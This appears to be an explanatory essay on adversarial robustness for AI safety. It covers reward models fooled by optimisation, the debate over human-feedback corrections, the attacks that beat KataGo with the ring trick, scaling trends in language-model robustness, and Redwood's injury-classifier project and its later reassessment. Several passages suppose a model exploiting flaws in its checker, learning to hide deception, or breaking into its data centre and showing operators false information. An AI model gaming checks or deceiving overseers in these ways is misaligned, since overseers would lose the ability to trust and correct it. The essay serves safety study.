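Suppose a reward model correctly scores all but one of 10,000 possible answers to a question. The exception is gibberish, which it scores above every good answer. A test on randomly chosen answers would put its accuracy at about 99.99%. But a training process that searches all 10,000 for the highest score will choose the gibberish. Real reward models have also given high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

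This is what an adversarial attack does, except that nobody intends it. The optimisation doesn't need to be sophisticated either, since the methods for finding adversarial images are much simpler than the networks they fool.

The pressure on a checker depends on its role. It is greatest when the checker's score directly trains the other model. It is much lower when the developer trains a model to imitate examples of human behaviour, or uses the checker only to inspect the finished model. Even then, a developer that has spent a lot of money on a model probably won't discard it after one failed inspection. It will adjust the training and inspect the model again, and after enough rounds it may end up with a model that passes only because of a flaw in the inspection.

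Fooling one of today's chatbots usually produces nothing worse than a bad answer. The FAR.AI researchers are concerned about much more capable systems, where a fooled checker could approve a model that pursues harmful goals. The checker's mistake might look trivial, but the approved model would cause the catastrophe. Because the researchers doubt that anyone will make checkers fully robust in time, they are most enthusiastic about designs that still work when some checkers are fooled. For example, a developer could use several checkers that work in very different ways and keep some of them out of training.

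### Whether human feedback can repair the checker

Another critic replied that this kind of training doesn't need a robust reward model. If the chatbot starts producing gibberish, people will rate it poorly. The developer then retrains the reward model on those ratings and continues training the chatbot. The reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the chatbot currently gives, until the next round of human feedback.

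On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive, because people have to supply more corrections, but doesn't make it dangerous. The critic added that larger models seem to need fewer corrections, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix a reward model that produces bad chatbots.

The FAR.AI side accepted that training degrades more gracefully with repeated feedback than with a reward model that nobody updates. But the number of corrections could be enormous if each one fixes a single error and leaves similar errors in place. Teaching a model to do things that people can't do may also take far more training than teaching it to follow instructions, so the model could find and exploit errors faster than people can correct them.

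They also worried about what a model learns before the correction arrives. If training briefly rewards deception, a later penalty might remove the deceptive tendency or teach the model to hide it better. One remedy they suggested is to return to the chatbot from before the error, correct the reward model and train again from there, so that the final chatbot is never rewarded for the error. This would be slower, and it still relies on people noticing that something went wrong.

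The critic's argument is convincing where mistakes are visible and reversible, which covers most of what chatbots do today. It is weaker if the model's answers can also fool people, and the critic agreed that the method works only if people are hard to fool. The argument also doesn't cover a checker that must block a catastrophic action before it happens, because a correction would come too late. The critic acknowledged this limit, and assumed throughout that no single error would be disastrous.

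Robust models could also have a downside. If developers suspect that an AI system is hiding something, they may want to trick it into revealing what it has done, which is harder if the system resists every trick. The critic still thought that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

### The attack on a superhuman Go program

Developers could worry less about checkers if models became robust simply by becoming more capable. A system that understands its task better than any person might make fewer foolish mistakes, even under attack. The board game Go is a good test of this hope because Go programs have been far stronger than people for years.

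In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

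Wang and colleagues trained an opposing program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see its internal parameters. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

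Repeating the attack against the protected version of KataGo produced a new adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

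The adversary loses even to amateurs, so it can't be beating KataGo through general skill. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

This result refutes the idea that superhuman average performance guarantees robustness, but it is less clear how far it applies to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo also only plays Go, and a system with broader knowledge might understand a strange position that KataGo misjudges.

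Go should also be easier to defend than most tasks. The rules limit what an attacker can do each turn, and training a program to win rewards it for resisting its opponent.

### Three defences for Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether KataGo could be fixed. A Go program has no perturbation budget, so they used three other definitions of robustness. The first requires that nobody can make the program commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid. The second requires that training a successful adversary takes a lot of computing power, and the third requires that the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer.

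KataGo's developer had already tried one defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which the ring trick was under way. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. Both defences worked well against the adversaries used in training. The table shows what happened when Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries further or started new ones.

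| Defended program | Attack | Search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A variant of the ring trick | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | The last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 visits | 42% |
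| After nine rounds of training | A newly trained adversary, again with a ring | 512 visits | 81% |

The new adversary in the last row was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. It had no exposure to the intermediate versions, yet it ended up using the ring trick again. People find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

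The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might explain why KataGo misjudges a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect the cause is training a program only against itself, since an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it.

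At high levels of search, the adversaries won less often against the defended programs than they had against the undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues had also found that attackers needed more computing power for each gain in win rate once KataGo had trained on ring positions, and thought that much more of this training might make attacks impractical. But the programs failed all three of Tseng's definitions, most obviously the human one, since a beginner can learn to defend a ring after a short explanation.

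### Larger models and longer reasoning

The Go results come from one small family of programs. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, looked for a general trend by attacking language models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an e-mail is spam. The researchers added a short string of text to the end of the input and counted how often this turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

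Larger models were sometimes much more robust. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, model size made no visible difference.

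Size helped more consistently in models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, where each larger model resisted attacks better than the one before. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. If so, size helps a developer who is already working on robustness, but can't replace that work.

They also compared what attackers and defenders get for their computing power. Let *C_D* be the amount a defender spends on adversarial training, and *C_A* the amount an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a chart with logarithmic scales, a straight line between the two corresponds to

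$$C_A=k\,C_D^{\,s}$$

In the experiments, the slope *s* was below 1 for every model size. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. If both sides keep doubling their spending, the attacker's position improves.

But *k* was higher for larger models, so attacking them took more resources for the same resources spent on defence. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it, but that is a long extrapolation from small models and simple tasks. The commercial models of 2026 resist prompt injections better than their predecessors, but their developers also changed the safety training, so those results don't isolate the effect of size.

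Two studies of non-hostile changes to text also found that increasing model size helps less and less. In *FLUKE* (2025), spelling changes to school maths problems hurt Meta's Llama model far less at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, with no further gain at 405 billion. Size helped little with changes involving negation, which caused a robustness loss of 22% for the smallest model and 18% for the largest. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on text that software had cut into unusual pieces before the model read it. On maths problems in several languages, the loss fell from 21% with 4 billion parameters to 16% with 14 billion. Across tasks, most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion. An attacker would look for the worst change, so results like these give an optimistic picture of robustness under attack.

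Another way to use computing power is to let a model compute for longer before it answers. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this reliably makes language models more robust. For Go, the evidence is mixed. As KataGo's search rose from 4,096 visits to one million and then ten million, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 82% and then 72%. At ten million visits, KataGo was searching more than 2,000 times as much as at 4,096 and taking over an hour per move on good home hardware, yet it still lost most games. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

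Longer search can correct a misjudgement only if it reaches a position where the mistake is obvious. KataGo's evaluation often reflects the danger just before the opponent captures its ring of stones, when it is too late to save them. A language model that reasons for longer may detect many more attacks, but the same network produces the extra reasoning, which could contain the same error.

### Redwood's attempt at near-zero failure

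Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to meet the catastrophe standard directly. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as avoiding "even a single catastrophic failure" in use while still doing the task well. It assumes that people can recognise a catastrophe when they inspect an output, but that inspecting every output would cost too much once the system is in use.

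"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence injured a character, and the system discarded any sentence that scored too high. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

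The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

- **Attacks written by hand.** Paid contractors wrote injuries that the classifier rated as safe.
- **Paraphrases.** Another language model reworded the successful attacks, and the researchers kept versions that still fooled the classifier.
- **Attacks written with a tool.** The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

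The classifier rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, a threshold so cautious that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This hardly mattered, because the system could propose another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. But a story has many acceptable next sentences, and in a task with only one right answer, the same caution would often leave the system with no answer to give.

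On about 100,000 ordinary examples, which contained 2,447 injuries, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two afterwards. Even at that rate, one miss per 50,000 sentences, a system that checked 100 million similar sentences would miss about 2,000 injuries. The test was also too small to detect an improvement; the best and worst of the four versions differed by one missed injury.

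Attackers found failures much faster than random testing did. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. This is progress, but a determined attacker would hardly notice the difference, and the catastrophe standard requires that nobody can find a failure in years of trying. The remaining failures did seem milder. The worst example before the training revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst afterwards only implied that someone's father had died. This is weak evidence, however, because one researcher rated just ten examples per classifier.

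### Redwood's later view of its own claims

Redwood first announced these results in an optimistic blog post. In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the post's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. They had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they "fell well short of that target".

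A follow-up test undermined the claim that only mild failures remained. A team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the text through. The contractors had probably missed such cases because they were told to push the score as low as possible, which was easiest with borderline injuries.

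Ziegler also suspects that much of the measured improvement wasn't real robustness. The classifier may have learned to flag the style of the contractors' attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Retraining it more often would have forced the contractors to find new ones.

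He doesn't think the project proves the goal is impossible, because the team would now make several choices differently. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and it hadn't learned the attacks it was trained on. When the team replaced the very cautious cut-off with an ordinary one of 50%, the classifier rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-written attacks as safe, although most of them described injuries.

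Ziegler's most interesting proposal is to change what counts as a catastrophe. The classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, so a less capable model would fail more often. The disasters that worry Redwood most, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and showing its operators false information, would take great skill. A model can avoid these by not attempting them, which should be easier than recognising every injury in every possible story.

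This is a good reason for some optimism about the model that might cause the disaster, but it doesn't help the checker in the same way. A checker can't avoid failure by doing nothing, because it has to recognise dangerous actions, which may be harder to spot the more capable the other model is.
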